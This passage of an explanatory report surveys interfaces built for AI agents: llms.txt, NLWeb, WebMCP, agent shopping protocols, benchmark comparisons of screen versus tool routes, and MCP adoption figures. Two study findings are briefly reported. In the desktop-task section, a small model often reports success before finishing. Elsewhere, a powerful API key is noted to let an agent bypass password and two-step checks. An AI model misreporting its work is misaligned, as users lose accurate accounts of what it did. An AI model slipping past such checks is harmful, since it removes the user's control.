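Most of the spread comes from differences in the samples. Companies that buy search-marketing software are unusually likely to try anything that might bring visitors, and Linehan calls 28 percent an upper bound. Common Crawl sampled sites that had recently responded to its crawler, which excludes dead and unreachable ones. Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026) calculated its share from all 10,000 domains, including 4,211 that blocked the check or gave an unclear answer. Among the other 5,789, the share was 14.3 percent.

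An estimate from 2025 is likely to be far too low for 2026. Rankability found llms.txt files on 0.3 percent of the top 1,000 domains in June 2025 and on 8.7 percent a year later, although its methods later changed. Common Crawl quotes the Sistrix figure without describing the sample behind it. Common Crawl recorded the outcome for 4.9 million llms.txt addresses and found more than half a million files, but the Sistrix figure would imply only about 245. A tenth is therefore a fair guess for the share of active websites with an llms.txt file in mid-2026.

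Software often publishes a file without the site's owner deciding to. Common Crawl examined the content of 584,107 files and found that software had produced 68 percent of them from a template, which can list a site's pages but can't add information like the note about August. The website builder Wix alone accounted for 41 percent. Half of the files had the full structure that Howard describes, with a title, a summary and sections of links, but 23 percent contained no links at all. Files from one popular plug-in for the publishing system WordPress contained a median of 138 links and no summary, so an agent would have to read almost 9,000 tokens to get what is essentially an index of every page. Another 14,711 files came from a company that sells web addresses and only advertised the address.

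Nearly 45 percent of all the llms.txt files mention the Model Context Protocol, almost always because Wix has inserted a line that directs agents to a service they can call. Howard didn't plan for this, but Common Crawl concludes that llms.txt is now mainly used by a website builder to tell agents to call the service instead of reading the pages.

### Asking a site a question

NLWeb, which Microsoft introduced in 2025, lets an agent ask a site a question in ordinary language and get back the matching records. Every NLWeb endpoint, the address to which programs send their questions, is also an MCP server (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, *Towards an Agent-First Web*, 2026). An assistant that can use the library's tools can therefore also use an NLWeb site.

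Suppose the library set up such an endpoint and an agent asked, "Is there anything for a six-year-old after school this week?" The site's software would search the library's own records, with a language model to interpret the question and rank the results. Each result would come back as a labelled record, which might look like this in simplified form:

```json
{
  "@type": "Event",
  "name": "Bedtime stories",
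  "startDate": "2026-12-10T18:00",
  "location": "Central",
  "typicalAgeRange": "4-7"
}
```

The labels come from Schema.org, a vocabulary that the big search engines launched in 2011 so that site owners could label things such as events, recipes and products in the same way. Many owners have already added the labels to get better search listings, and NLWeb reuses them. With the labels, the agent doesn't have to guess whether "4-7" is an age or a time. But with NLWeb the owner, or a company working for the owner, has to run the search and pay for the model that interprets each question, whereas an llms.txt file costs almost nothing to serve.

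### What agents need in order to act

Finding the event is easier than booking a place at it. To book one, an agent without a purpose-built interface must use either the web page or an ordinary API, and Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) object to both in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*.

An agent that works from screenshots can't see the options in a closed menu. It can find them in the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, but the DOM also includes a lot of formatting and can exceed a million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, the price Lù and colleagues assume for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reading a million-token DOM at each of 20 steps would cost about $40. Heavy use by agents can also slow a site down for human visitors, and owners who respond with harder puzzles to keep bots out also exclude some people.

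An ordinary API avoids the clutter but usually offers far fewer actions than the page does. A shop's API may return a list of shoes but have no way to sort it, so the agent has to go back to the page. If an agent uses the APIs that a site built for its own pages, a powerful access key may let it bypass the password prompts and two-step checks that would have stopped it on the screen.

Lù and colleagues therefore propose what they call an agentic web interface, designed for agents from the start. They deliberately offer no prototype, because they want researchers, site developers and users to work out the design together. They do set out six principles:

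- Standardised: an action such as sorting a list should work in the same way on every site.
- Human-centric: the user should be able to pause the agent and change its task.
- Safe: the site should limit what agents can see and do, for example by requiring the user's agreement before an agent deletes an account.
- Optimal representations: the agent should get the information it needs and no more. A photo gallery might send small copies of its pictures instead of 100 megabytes of large ones.
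- Efficient to host: agents should not add to a site's computing load. A queue could limit how many visit at once.
- Developer-friendly: the interface must fit the software that already runs the site.

Lù and colleagues argue that MCP falls short of this in two ways. First, the protocol does not keep track of a website's state, so an agent that has fetched a list of shoes must request it again to sort it by price. This objection is weaker now that a tool can give such a list an identifier, as with the library's basket of books. Second, every server names its inputs differently. To fetch a file from the code-sharing site GitHub, an agent must give the project's owner and name, while GitLab, a rival, requires a project number. A capable model can read both descriptions and use either server, but a shared standard would help anyone who wants to train or test agents on many sites at once.

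### Tools inside the page

Later in 2025, a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt built VOIX, a working version of part of this idea, and described it in *Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025). A developer using VOIX adds two new kinds of element to a page's HTML. A `<tool>` element names an action and its inputs, and a `<context>` element contains facts the agent needs, such as the tasks on a to-do list. An extension in the user's browser collects these elements and passes them to the user's chosen language model. When the model calls a tool, the extension triggers the page's own code.

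Under this arrangement, the website never receives the user's conversation with the model, and the model receives only what the developer has put into the elements, not the whole page. The user's model provider does the computing, so the site owner does not have to pay for it.

Schultze and colleagues tested VOIX at a three-day event with 16 people, some of whom had no web development experience. They worked in six teams, and each team built a working application, including a drawing program, a fitness planner and a project-management tool. The participants gave VOIX an average of 72 on a standard usability scale, slightly above the usual average of 68. The researchers then timed 11 tasks in three of the applications, using VOIX and two agents that used the ordinary page. VOIX took about 1 second to rotate a triangle by 90 degrees, while Perplexity's Comet browser took 89 seconds and the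 other agent failed. A week's training plan took 14 seconds with VOIX, almost 4 minutes with Comet and 21 minutes with the other agent.

VOIX had an advantage in this comparison because the developers had built tools for the kinds of action the tasks required. Schultze and colleagues admit that real sites are harder. If developers make a separate tool for each button, the agent saves little time. If they make one tool for a whole job, the agent is fast until a user wants something the developers did not foresee. And if they change the page but forget to update the tools, the tools no longer match the page.

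WebMCP applies the same approach on a much larger scale. Engineers at Microsoft and Google are developing it as a proposed web standard, which Chrome for Developers (2026) describes as a way to tell agents what each feature of a page is for. A page can offer a tool in two ways. Its developers can write the tool in JavaScript, the language that runs inside web pages, and give it a name, a description and a schema, as in MCP. Or they can add a few labels to a form that is already there, as Klepper (2026), in *Declarative API*, explains. For the library's reservation form, the labels might be:

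```html
<form toolname="reserve_book"
      tooldescription="Hold a copy for the signed-in member for seven days.">
  <input name="book_id">
  <select name="branch">
    <option>Central</option>
    <option>Harbour</option>
  </select>
  <button>Reserve</button>
</form>
```

The browser turns the form into a tool with two inputs, and people can still use the form as before. Another label, `toolautosubmit`, shown in an example in InfoQ (2026), lets the agent submit the form without waiting for the user to click.

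Despite its name, WebMCP does not use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to carry messages. An MCP server can respond to an agent whether or not anybody has the website open, whereas WebMCP tools exist only while the page is open in a browser, and they act within the user's signed-in session. *When to use WebMCP and MCP* (Klepper and Kulikowski, 2026) compares MCP to a company's call centre and WebMCP to an expert in its shop. An agent can discover a page's WebMCP tools only by opening the page.

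WebMCP reached live products in August 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, the shopping platform Shopify added ten tools to every store that uses Liquid, its standard page system. A day later Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, previewed a switch that adds tools to a site without changing the site's code. OpenAI then let ChatGPT's desktop browser use such tools. Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge supported WebMCP only as a public trial, and in October Chrome for Developers still described it as a proposal that might change.

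Shopify and Cloudflare write the tools as well as delivering them. Shopify chose the ten actions and wrote their descriptions, and merchants didn't have to install anything. Developers who use Hydrogen, Shopify's system for custom-built stores, can switch the tools off with one setting, according to Shopify's *Web MCP tools*. Search Engine Journal found nothing in the documentation about whether other merchants could remove or reword a tool. As Wix did with llms.txt files, the platform made the decision for its customers. This spreads agent interfaces much faster than persuading shopkeepers one at a time, but a tool that is the same in every shop leaves out anything that only an individual shopkeeper knows.

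### The dispute over a second description

Apple opposes WebMCP. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) reports that Mike Wyrzykowski set out the objections of the team behind Safari, Apple's browser, in June 2026. Wyrzykowski argued that if an agent has trouble using a page, the page's HTML and ARIA labels are inadequate. ARIA labels tell screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people, what each part of a page does. Better labels would help agents, blind people and everyone else, while WebMCP tools help only agents. *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, on hidde.blog, quotes the further objection that nothing guarantees a tool does what its description says. The model still has to interpret ambiguous text, as it would with a button.

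The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which oversees web standards, has a Technical Architecture Group (TAG) that reviews such proposals. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) records the group's discussions up to early August, in which members disagreed about WebMCP. One member feared that it would create security and privacy vulnerabilities that nobody knows how to fix. Another liked how it would work for developers but asked whether better forms could do the same job. Supporters of WebMCP answered that agents already read pages and fill in forms, so the dangers exist without it and need to be fixed elsewhere. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on WebMCP, later asked the group for evidence that better HTML would be enough.

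The two sides disagree most about tools written in JavaScript, which add a second description of the page that can stop matching the first, as Schultze and colleagues feared for VOIX. The labelled form is closer to what Apple wants, because the agent and the user share one form and any change a developer makes applies to both. But labels can't describe actions that have no form, such as "rotate this triangle" in a drawing program, and better HTML would not obviously provide one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has taken a neutral position. Without Apple and Mozilla, site owners who want to reach every visitor's agent cannot rely on WebMCP alone.

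### One purchase, step by step

The most elaborate interfaces are for shopping, because a purchase involves money and a second party who may later dispute it. ChatGPT used to recommend products and send shoppers to the merchant's website to pay. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout. Fortune (2025) describes it as a "Buy" button in the chat, after which the shopper is asked to confirm the order, shipping and payment details. It ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe.

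Suppose a shopper asked for a teapot that costs less than $40. Under the protocol as OpenAI and Stripe first published it, the purchase went as follows:

1. Product data. The shop had already sent OpenAI a list of its products, with prices and stock, and ChatGPT picked a teapot from it.
2. Basket. ChatGPT sent the item and the delivery address to the shop's server. The server replied with the price, the tax and the delivery options.
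3. Consent. The shopper checked the total and confirmed the purchase.
4. Payment. ChatGPT did not give the shop the card number. It passed on a payment credential that worked only for that shop and only up to an agreed amount, and the shop charged the teapot to it.
5. Confirmation. The shop's server created the order and sent back its details, which ChatGPT showed to the shopper.

The shop remained the seller and could refuse the order. Its server did the work of its checkout page, which the shopper never saw.

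This way of buying was short-lived for Shopify merchants. Since late March 2026, according to The Keyword, shoppers who find a Shopify product in ChatGPT have paid on the merchant's own website, which opens in a browser inside the app or in a new tab. The agent still receives product data. Digiday reports that Shopify makes eligible products available to AI platforms automatically, so merchants don't have to build a ChatGPT app.

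Since August, an agent has been able to help on that screen too. If the shopper opens the teapot shop in ChatGPT's desktop browser, ChatGPT can find the ten tools listed in Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts*. It calls `search_catalog` to find teapots, `get_product` to check the details, and `update_cart` to put the teapot in the basket on the shopper's screen. nekuda's *Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP* reports that the searches go to the same MCP server that agents elsewhere use to shop at the store.

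The next tool, `proceed_to_checkout`, opens the checkout page with the basket filled but does not complete the purchase. The shopper can then pay by hand, or ChatGPT can continue by clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* states that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before a purchase and again immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website. A shop cannot give this approval for the shopper in a tool's description. Once the order is placed, the shop's page confirms it, and the shopper or ChatGPT can deal with it afterwards through another Shopify tool, `manage_orders`.

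This route is live, but nobody outside the companies knows how much people use it. Search Engine Journal found that neither OpenAI nor Shopify had published figures for tool calls, errors, checkouts or sales. OpenAI and Google also had not published tests to support their claim that WebMCP is faster and more reliable than clicking.

Both versions of the teapot purchase depend on a shopper who is looking at a screen. If the shopper tells an agent to buy the teapot when its price falls below $30, and this happens while they sleep, the shop and the bank need other proof that the shopper agreed. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to provide it. The shopper signs a digital "mandate", which others can check, and any later change to it invalidates the signature. A shopper who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs an instruction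 with limits, such as the kind of item and the highest price. The agent must later show that its purchase falls within those limits. In a dispute, the bank can compare the order with the mandate.

The Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google announced with Shopify and several large retailers in January 2026, covers the rest of the transaction. A shop publishes a file listing what its systems can do for an agent, such as checkout or order tracking, and the agent reads the file before starting. The protocol can carry the signed mandates as proof of consent. Neither of Google's protocols moves money itself, so a purchase that uses them works only if the shop, the agent's maker and a payment company have all built support for them. A signed mandate goes further than either version of the teapot purchase, since it lets an agent spend money while its owner is asleep. A bank can check the agent's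 spending limits only if someone has set them.

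## How much agents gain from interfaces built for them

Interfaces for agents cost money to build and maintain. If agents fail without them, they can't use the software of businesses that leave it unchanged. If agents can manage with ordinary pages and screens, rebuilding only makes their work cheaper and faster. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tested how much the interface matters by giving the same models the same tasks through different interfaces.

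### Four routes into the same shops

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, compared four ways for an agent to shop. They used four simulated online shops that sell computer parts and other electronics, with 4,421 product offers from a 2024 archive of the web. The 91 tasks ranged from finding every offer for one exact processor to finding compact keyboards that suit remote work on a laptop. Some asked for the cheapest offer, and others required the agent to fill a basket or check out. Four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4) attempted the tasks by each route:

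- HTML: the agent opened the shops' ordinary pages, clicked links and filled in forms. It read a text outline of each page instead of a picture, because adding screenshots had made it perform worse in earlier tests.
- Retrieval: a search engine crawled all four shops in advance, removed the menus and stored the remaining text. The agent searched this store and never visited the shops.
- MCP: each shop ran its own server, with its own tool names and its own format for results.
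- NLWeb: each shop answered questions in ordinary language, and all four labelled their records in the same way.

Most search tasks had several right answers, so an agent could be partly right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of the agent's answers that are right, and recall (R), the share of the right answers that the agent found. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If there are 10 right offers and the agent returns 8, of which 6 are right, then P = 0.75, R = 0.60 and F1 = 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67. An agent can't get a high score by returning everything in the shop, because its precision would be low, or by returning one safe answer, because its recall would be low.

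The agents that used HTML averaged exactly 0.67. The table also gives the share of tasks agents got completely right and what 1,000 tasks would cost at the prices the researchers paid.

| Route | F1 | Completely right | Tokens per task | Seconds per task | Cost of 1,000 tasks | Cost per task completely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.67 | 57% | 241,000 | 291 | $520 | $0.91 |
| Retrieval | 0.77 | 68% | 47,000 | 50 | $100 | $0.15 |
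| MCP | 0.75 | 62% | 140,000 | 62 | $270 | $0.44 |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | 71,000 | 53 | $100 | $0.16 |

The last column is higher than the cost of a single attempt because failed attempts cost money too. Through HTML, for example, $520 buys 570 correct results. An agent doing the 1,000 tasks one after another would need about 81 hours through HTML and 14 to 17 hours by the other routes. The choice of route therefore affected cost and time much more than it affected success.

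Most of the saving came from reading less. An agent using HTML took 23 steps on average, because even a simple search meant opening the site, finding the search box, submitting the form and reading the results page. The MCP and NLWeb agents made four to six searches per task, and they needed four to search each shop once. The choice of model affected cost even more than the choice of interface. With HTML, an average task cost $0.08 using GPT-5 mini and $1.05 using Claude Sonnet 4.

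Retrieval did at least as well as MCP and NLWeb, although the shops had built nothing for agents to search. Anyone who can crawl a shop's pages can build the index that retrieval uses, without the owner's help. Buying still depended on special functions that the researchers had written for filling baskets and checking out. A real shop can also block the crawler, and a stored copy goes out of date, so a live server is better for facts that change by the hour. The simulated shops had a fixed set of offers, so the test could not measure how outdated prices would affect a retrieval agent.

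### Vague requests and purchases

The overall averages hide large differences between kinds of task. These are the F1 scores for each kind, averaged over the four models:

| Kind of task | HTML | Retrieval | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact product | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Vague request | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Cheapest offer | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Basket and checkout | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

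When the shopper named an exact product, HTML scored at least 13 points below every other route. It beat retrieval and MCP on vague requests, and narrowly beat NLWeb on searches for the cheapest offer. There were only 19 vague tasks and 26 cheapest-offer tasks, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the other routes no longer had a large lead.

A likely reason is that the models chose badly among the many candidates the tools supplied. In the runs with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 that Steiner and colleagues examined, agents using MCP returned 330 wrong products and missed only 99 right ones. A shop's server can return 40 keyboards with their dimensions, but the model still has to judge which would suit someone who works on trains. With MCP, GPT-4.1 got 11 percent of the vague tasks completely right, while the stronger GPT-5 got 47 percent.

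GPT-4.1 completed all 15 basket and checkout tasks through the ordinary pages, and no model completed all of them through any other interface. GPT-5, a newer model, completed only 67 percent through the ordinary pages but 93 percent through MCP. On this evidence, an agent did not need a special interface to buy something, but its success depended less on the model when it had one.

### Screens and tools on the desktop

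The HTML agents in the shops read text. A computer-use agent has a harder job because it works through the human interface, reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten open-source desktop programs, including the code editor VS Code, the 3D graphics program Blender and the flashcard program Anki. The researchers added code to the programs to detect when the agent had completed a step, however it did so, so that they could judge each route fairly.

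With the screen alone, the agent completed 142 tasks, or 70.65 percent. With MCP alone it completed 107, or 53.23 percent, and with both it completed 151, or 75.12 percent. MCP alone did much worse than the human interface on the desktop, although it had done better in the shops.

The most likely reason is that the shops' tools covered the tasks better. Researchers had built them for searching, filling a basket and paying, which is what the tasks required. The desktop programs' MCP servers came from the programs' developers or from volunteers, with no guarantee that they covered everything a program can do. Such servers may offer fewer actions than the human interface, as Lù and colleagues noted of ordinary APIs. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They find that unreliable clicking and typing over long jobs holds back agents that use screens, while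 gaps in the available commands hold back agents that use typed commands.

Difficulty can therefore change which route performs better. Yan and colleagues graded their tasks by the number of steps needed on the screen. The 73 easy tasks took up to five steps, the 83 medium ones between five and ten, and the 45 hard ones more than ten. But these grades only measure how hard a task is through the screen. One tool call might replace twelve clicks, which makes a "hard" task easy for an agent with the right tool, and an "easy" task of two clicks is impossible through MCP if the tool doesn't exist.

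The agent with both routes did best in this test, and it can fall back on the screen where a tool is missing. According to *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Song and colleagues found in 2025 that agents with both APIs and browsing also did best on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and that agents with APIs beat agents that could only browse.

### Tools that agents ignore

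Giving an agent both the screen and tools helps only if it chooses well between them. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 309 desktop tasks with two versions of the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, one that reasons in writing before it acts and one that does not. Both could use the screen and call MCP tools from a collection of 120. The researchers ran each test five times.

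Adding the tools raised the reasoning version's success rate from 30.5 to 34.5 percent but lowered the non-reasoning version's from 25.4 to 19.5 percent. The non-reasoning version got some tool names wrong and often reported success before it had finished. In the spreadsheet tasks it never called a tool, yet its success rate still fell from 17.0 to 7.2 percent. Apparently, just having the tool definitions in its context made it perform worse, which fits the warning in MCP's guidance that loading too many definitions has this effect.

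Even the reasoning version called a tool on only 55 of the 230 tasks where one could have helped, or 23.9 percent, out of 309 tasks in total. In the media player VLC, tools could have helped with 16 of 17 tasks, but neither version ever called one. These are small models, but Fan and colleagues quote an earlier result from the same benchmark in which even strong models called tools on only 36.3 percent of tasks.

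The researchers then trained the reasoning version with an extra reward for calling tools. It then used tools on 33 percent of spreadsheet tasks, up from 3 percent, but its success on new tasks did not improve. An owner who builds a tool server therefore pays the full cost and may get only part of the benefit, at least until model companies train their models to use such tools well.

### How far screens have caught up

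AI agents have quickly become better at using screens since late 2024. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Programming with Pixels*, tested successive Claude models on 300 programming tasks in VS Code. Each model worked first with only a mouse and keyboard, then also with two text APIs, one for editing files and one for running typed commands.

| Model | Screen only | With two text APIs | Gap in points |
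|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.5% | 45.5% | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.7% | 49.4% | 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.9% | 50.7% | 27.8 |

These models came out between October 2024 and May 2025. Success through the screen more than doubled in that time, while success with the text APIs rose by about a tenth. The newest model still succeeded more than twice as often with the APIs as without them. Agents with the file API solved all the short exercises that only required completing a simple function, while agents limited to the screen solved a quarter of them. The models often typed into the wrong box or described text that was not on the screen. One agent that had to set a line width to 50 typed the number into the search bar above the setting.

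The test also put agents using the screen at a disadvantage because the researchers stopped each agent after 20 steps, and working by mouse and keyboard usually takes more steps. The two APIs weren't invented for agents, since programmers have edited files and typed commands for decades. The gap is therefore better evidence of how much agents gained from text in general than of how much they would gain from an MCP server.

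If the gap had kept shrinking by about one point a month, it would have closed in the second half of 2027, but there is some evidence that it closed sooner. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compared the two routes again in November 2026 on four tasks from research competitions, using recent versions of Google's Gemini Flash. Each pair of tests used the same model, inputs and available operations, and differed only in the way of giving commands. All scores are out of 100.

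| Task | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a described place in a simulated building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Find a place by asking a guide for directions | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Mark the part of a 3D scene to touch, such as a drawer handle | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Mark the moving objects in a video that match a sentence | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The scores differ by four points at most, and the model did better with the screen on two of the four tasks. This is a cleaner comparison than the earlier ones, but the software was unusual because the researchers had built each program for a computer-use agent, with clearly labelled controls and few distractions. The results show that having to point and click barely lowers a modern model's scores when the screen is good, but the researchers didn't test the model on software like an insurance company's twenty-year-old claims system.

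For ordinary software, Aggarwal and Welleck report that the strongest agents in ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from the AI company NeoCognition, succeeded at least as often through screens as through APIs. Models also score high on OSWorld-Verified, a widely used set of desktop tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists several that scored between 73 and 81 percent by mid-2026.

Other results suggest that agents still lose something by relying on screenshots. *StateAct*, a method from July 2026, has the agent read a program's internal state, such as the contents of a document, before it looks at the screen. The method raised the score of a model with 31 billion parameters from 66.9 to 81.1 percent on OSWorld-Verified, and from 7.6 to 43.2 percent on the much harder OSWorld 2.0. Some of the gain may come from better planning, since the method also changes how the agent keeps track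 of a long job. But a gain of more than 35 points on OSWorld 2.0 would be surprising if the screen already gave the model everything it needed.

A small error rate per step can cause many failures over a long task. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2 percent of its steps and every mistake ruins the task. It would finish 63 percent of its tasks (0.98²³) if each took 23 steps, the average for the HTML agents in the shops, but 90 percent (0.98⁵) if each took five tool calls. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true difference should be smaller. But two interfaces that perform equally well on short tasks may still differ on long ones.

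With those reservations, the strongest models now seem to succeed about as often through a reasonably good graphical interface as through an API. An interface built for agents is still most likely to determine whether the agent succeeds at all when the model is small, the job is long or the software is cluttered.

### Why screens still cost more

The two routes had nearly equal success, but Aggarwal and Welleck say that one may be more efficient than the other. Their comparison covers only the scores.

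Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* reports a test on a single administration panel, the kind of page staff use to manage a company's records. A computer-use agent needed 53 steps and 551,000 tokens, while an agent with an API needed 8 calls and 12,000 tokens. Reflex sells software that generates such APIs, so it had a reason to choose a flattering example, and one panel is a very small sample. The result is still useful because it can be broken down into the number of steps and the tokens used in each. The computer-use agent took 6.6 times as many steps and used about 6.9 times as many tokens per step, which together make roughly 45 times as many tokens.

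Better models can reduce the number of steps, since they spend fewer on recovering from wrong clicks. The tokens per step are harder to cut. A screenshot takes up roughly 2,000 tokens in the tests by Fan and colleagues, and an agent needs to remember what it saw earlier. If it sent every screenshot so far to the model at each step, a task of *n* steps would involve *n*(*n* + 1)/2 screenshot readings. A 53-step task would involve 1,431 readings, or almost 2.9 million tokens. Keeping only the last four screenshots reduces this to 206 readings and about 412,000 tokens. Developers therefore limit how far back an agent can see, so it may forget something it needs.

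Adding tools does not always reduce an agent's input. When Fan and colleagues gave tools to the reasoning version of their model, its input rose from 313,000 to 337,000 tokens per task because it kept looking at the screen as well. They then deleted the screenshot that followed each successful tool call and kept two recent screenshots instead of four, which cut the input by about a third but lowered success by 3.9 percentage points. After they trained the model to work with this shorter record, it completed 37.8 percent of tasks, compared with 33.0 percent with the full record, at 53 percent of the input cost.

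However, deleting screenshots can hide failures. A find-and-replace tool may report success when it has replaced nothing, and only the screenshot would have shown that.

Computer-use agents can also take screenshots less often. The agent in the November 2026 tests could send up to 16 mouse and keyboard inputs in one batch and take a single screenshot at the end. This works when the agent can predict how the program will respond, such as when it fills in a familiar form. But if an unexpected message appears after the third of 16 inputs, the remaining 13 may go to the wrong place.

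Falling token prices would lower both bills without changing the ratio between them, but the ratio would matter less. At the prices in the shopping test, using NLWeb instead of HTML saves $420 per 1,000 tasks. A company that runs ten million of these tasks a year would save $4.2 million, while a person who shops once a week would save about $22 a year. That person might care more about waiting one minute instead of five.

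### What the tests leave out

Researchers comparing interfaces often change other things at the same time, which makes the effect of the interface hard to measure. *ASIL* (2026) describes a benchmark of 380 tasks in which one agent receives the software's state as structured text and another receives screenshots. The agent with structured text also got hints about what would count as success, while the other got only the instruction. *ASIL* acknowledges that its main comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the interface. The shopping test has a milder form of this problem. The retrieval, MCP and NLWeb agents used a modern index that searches by meaning, while the HTML agents had to use each shop's own search box, so part of the gain may have come from better search.

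Most of the experiments also took place in software that the researchers controlled, and they had no reason to block their own agents. A real shop's website may block an automated visitor or ask it to prove that it is human. Real pages and tools also change without notice, and a test that lasts an afternoon can't measure how often those changes would make an agent fail over a year.

The scores also don't measure how much harm a failure does. An agent that finds no keyboard and an agent that orders the wrong one have both failed, but only the second has spent the shopper's money. Success rates therefore can't show whether a tool with a few well-defined inputs would prevent some harmful mistakes or let an agent make them faster.

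Finally, the researchers needed tasks that a program could grade. Each task had a right answer or a correct final state, which the agent could reach using only what was in the software. Few office tasks are like that. An employee updating a customer's record may first have to ask a colleague what the customer meant on the phone, and no interface in these tests, for people or for agents, contained that kind of information.

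## Who is doing the rebuilding, and why

Whoever runs the agent gets most of the savings from an agent interface, but the owner of the service usually pays to build it. In the shopping test, NLWeb made the agents' work much cheaper, but real shops would have had to pay for the endpoints. Even so, companies and hobbyists are building thousands of agent interfaces, and AI now helps write many of them.

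### What the adoption figures count

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves more public records than other agent interfaces do. Its largest adoption figure is for development kits, the ready-made code programmers use to build clients and servers. MCP's July 2026 release announcement reports close to half a billion downloads of the main kits a month. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) puts the figure for the protocol's first year at 97 million a month.

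Downloads overstate use, because a computer may download software and never run it, or download it again the next day. Stein (2026) explains in *How are AI agents used?* that downloads of finished MCP servers count installations, not calls to tools. A coding agent that starts on a new virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) has to install its servers again. A company that starts 50 such machines a day, with one server each, adds about 1,500 downloads a month, even if no agent ever calls a tool. Downloads also miss some use, since an assistant can call a server on the web without installing anything. Stein suggests that downloads mostly show what developers are trying out.

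Tool calls are a more direct measure. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes MCP, ChatGPT users' MCP calls reached 98 times their January level in August 2026, after more than doubling in a month. The foundation did not give the January number, so the August total may still be small. The number of users probably grew less than the number of calls, because one request can produce several calls. For example, an assistant that prepares someone for a meeting might check a calendar, Slack messages, emails and documents. OpenAI was also making connected tools easier to find in ChatGPT at the time.

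Two companies give figures that are easier to interpret. Resend, a service for sending email, received more than a million MCP calls in one month. Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers find faults in their systems, reports that agents make nearly 20 percent of its interactive queries. The share is probably lower in most other businesses, because engineers took up agents early.

Counts of servers need the same care. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 listings from six online directories and discarded more than half as invalid or low-value, including inactive copies, empty placeholders and projects without working code. The remaining 8,401 projects were 8,060 servers and 341 clients.

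The official MCP registry has since grown far beyond that. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 49,562 records by 24 October. If the two papers' counts are comparable, net growth rose from about 195 servers a day before 22 August to about 400 a day after.

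Many of these servers don't work. Afsar picked 400 at random from those that run on a user's own computer and tried each one once, without supplying passwords or fixing anything. Only 195 worked, and 150 never started. Another 53 required credentials, so they may work for people who have an account. Even if half the servers in the registry don't work, it now contains more working servers than Guo and colleagues found a year earlier.

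### Who builds the servers

Most of the builders are individuals. In June 2026 Chidambaram and colleagues found 148,919 GitHub projects connected with MCP, and kept 33,319 after removing empty projects and apparent toys. Individual accounts owned 76 percent of the 28,325 projects that the researchers then classified, and organisations owned the rest. Nearly all the projects used MCP for a practical purpose, such as reading email, trading shares, booking travel or searching laws.

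Users, however, favour companies' official servers. Stein examined 177,436 tools on public servers created up to February 2026. Official servers from companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Google offered less than 5 percent of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

The work has also gone much further in programming than in other fields. Software development and other computing jobs accounted for 67 percent of the tools and about 90 percent of server downloads. Some riskier uses are growing from a low base. Stein counted 47 servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Over the whole period, tools that change something, such as a file or an account, rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads.

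An MCP server can take little work to build if a company already has an API. In *From REST to MCP* (2025), Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues studied 116 official servers and found that 88.6 percent relied at least partly on the company's existing API. Most of the tools just passed requests on to it. The typical server offered only 19 percent of the API's operations, and GitHub's had 51 tools for an API with more than 600 operations.

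Software can do much of this work. Mastouri and colleagues wrote a program that reads the formal description of an API and generates an MCP server from it. In their tests, 76 percent of the sampled tools worked, and 94.2 percent did after the program repaired faults in the descriptions. An owner whose records are on paper would have much more to do.

AI agents increasingly help write the servers too. Stein looked for traces of them in each project's first month, such as a line that credits Claude as co-author or a settings file for a coding agent. The share of new servers with such a trace rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. The method misses any help that left no trace. It also counts a server on the basis of a single trace, so AI did not necessarily write 62 percent of the code.

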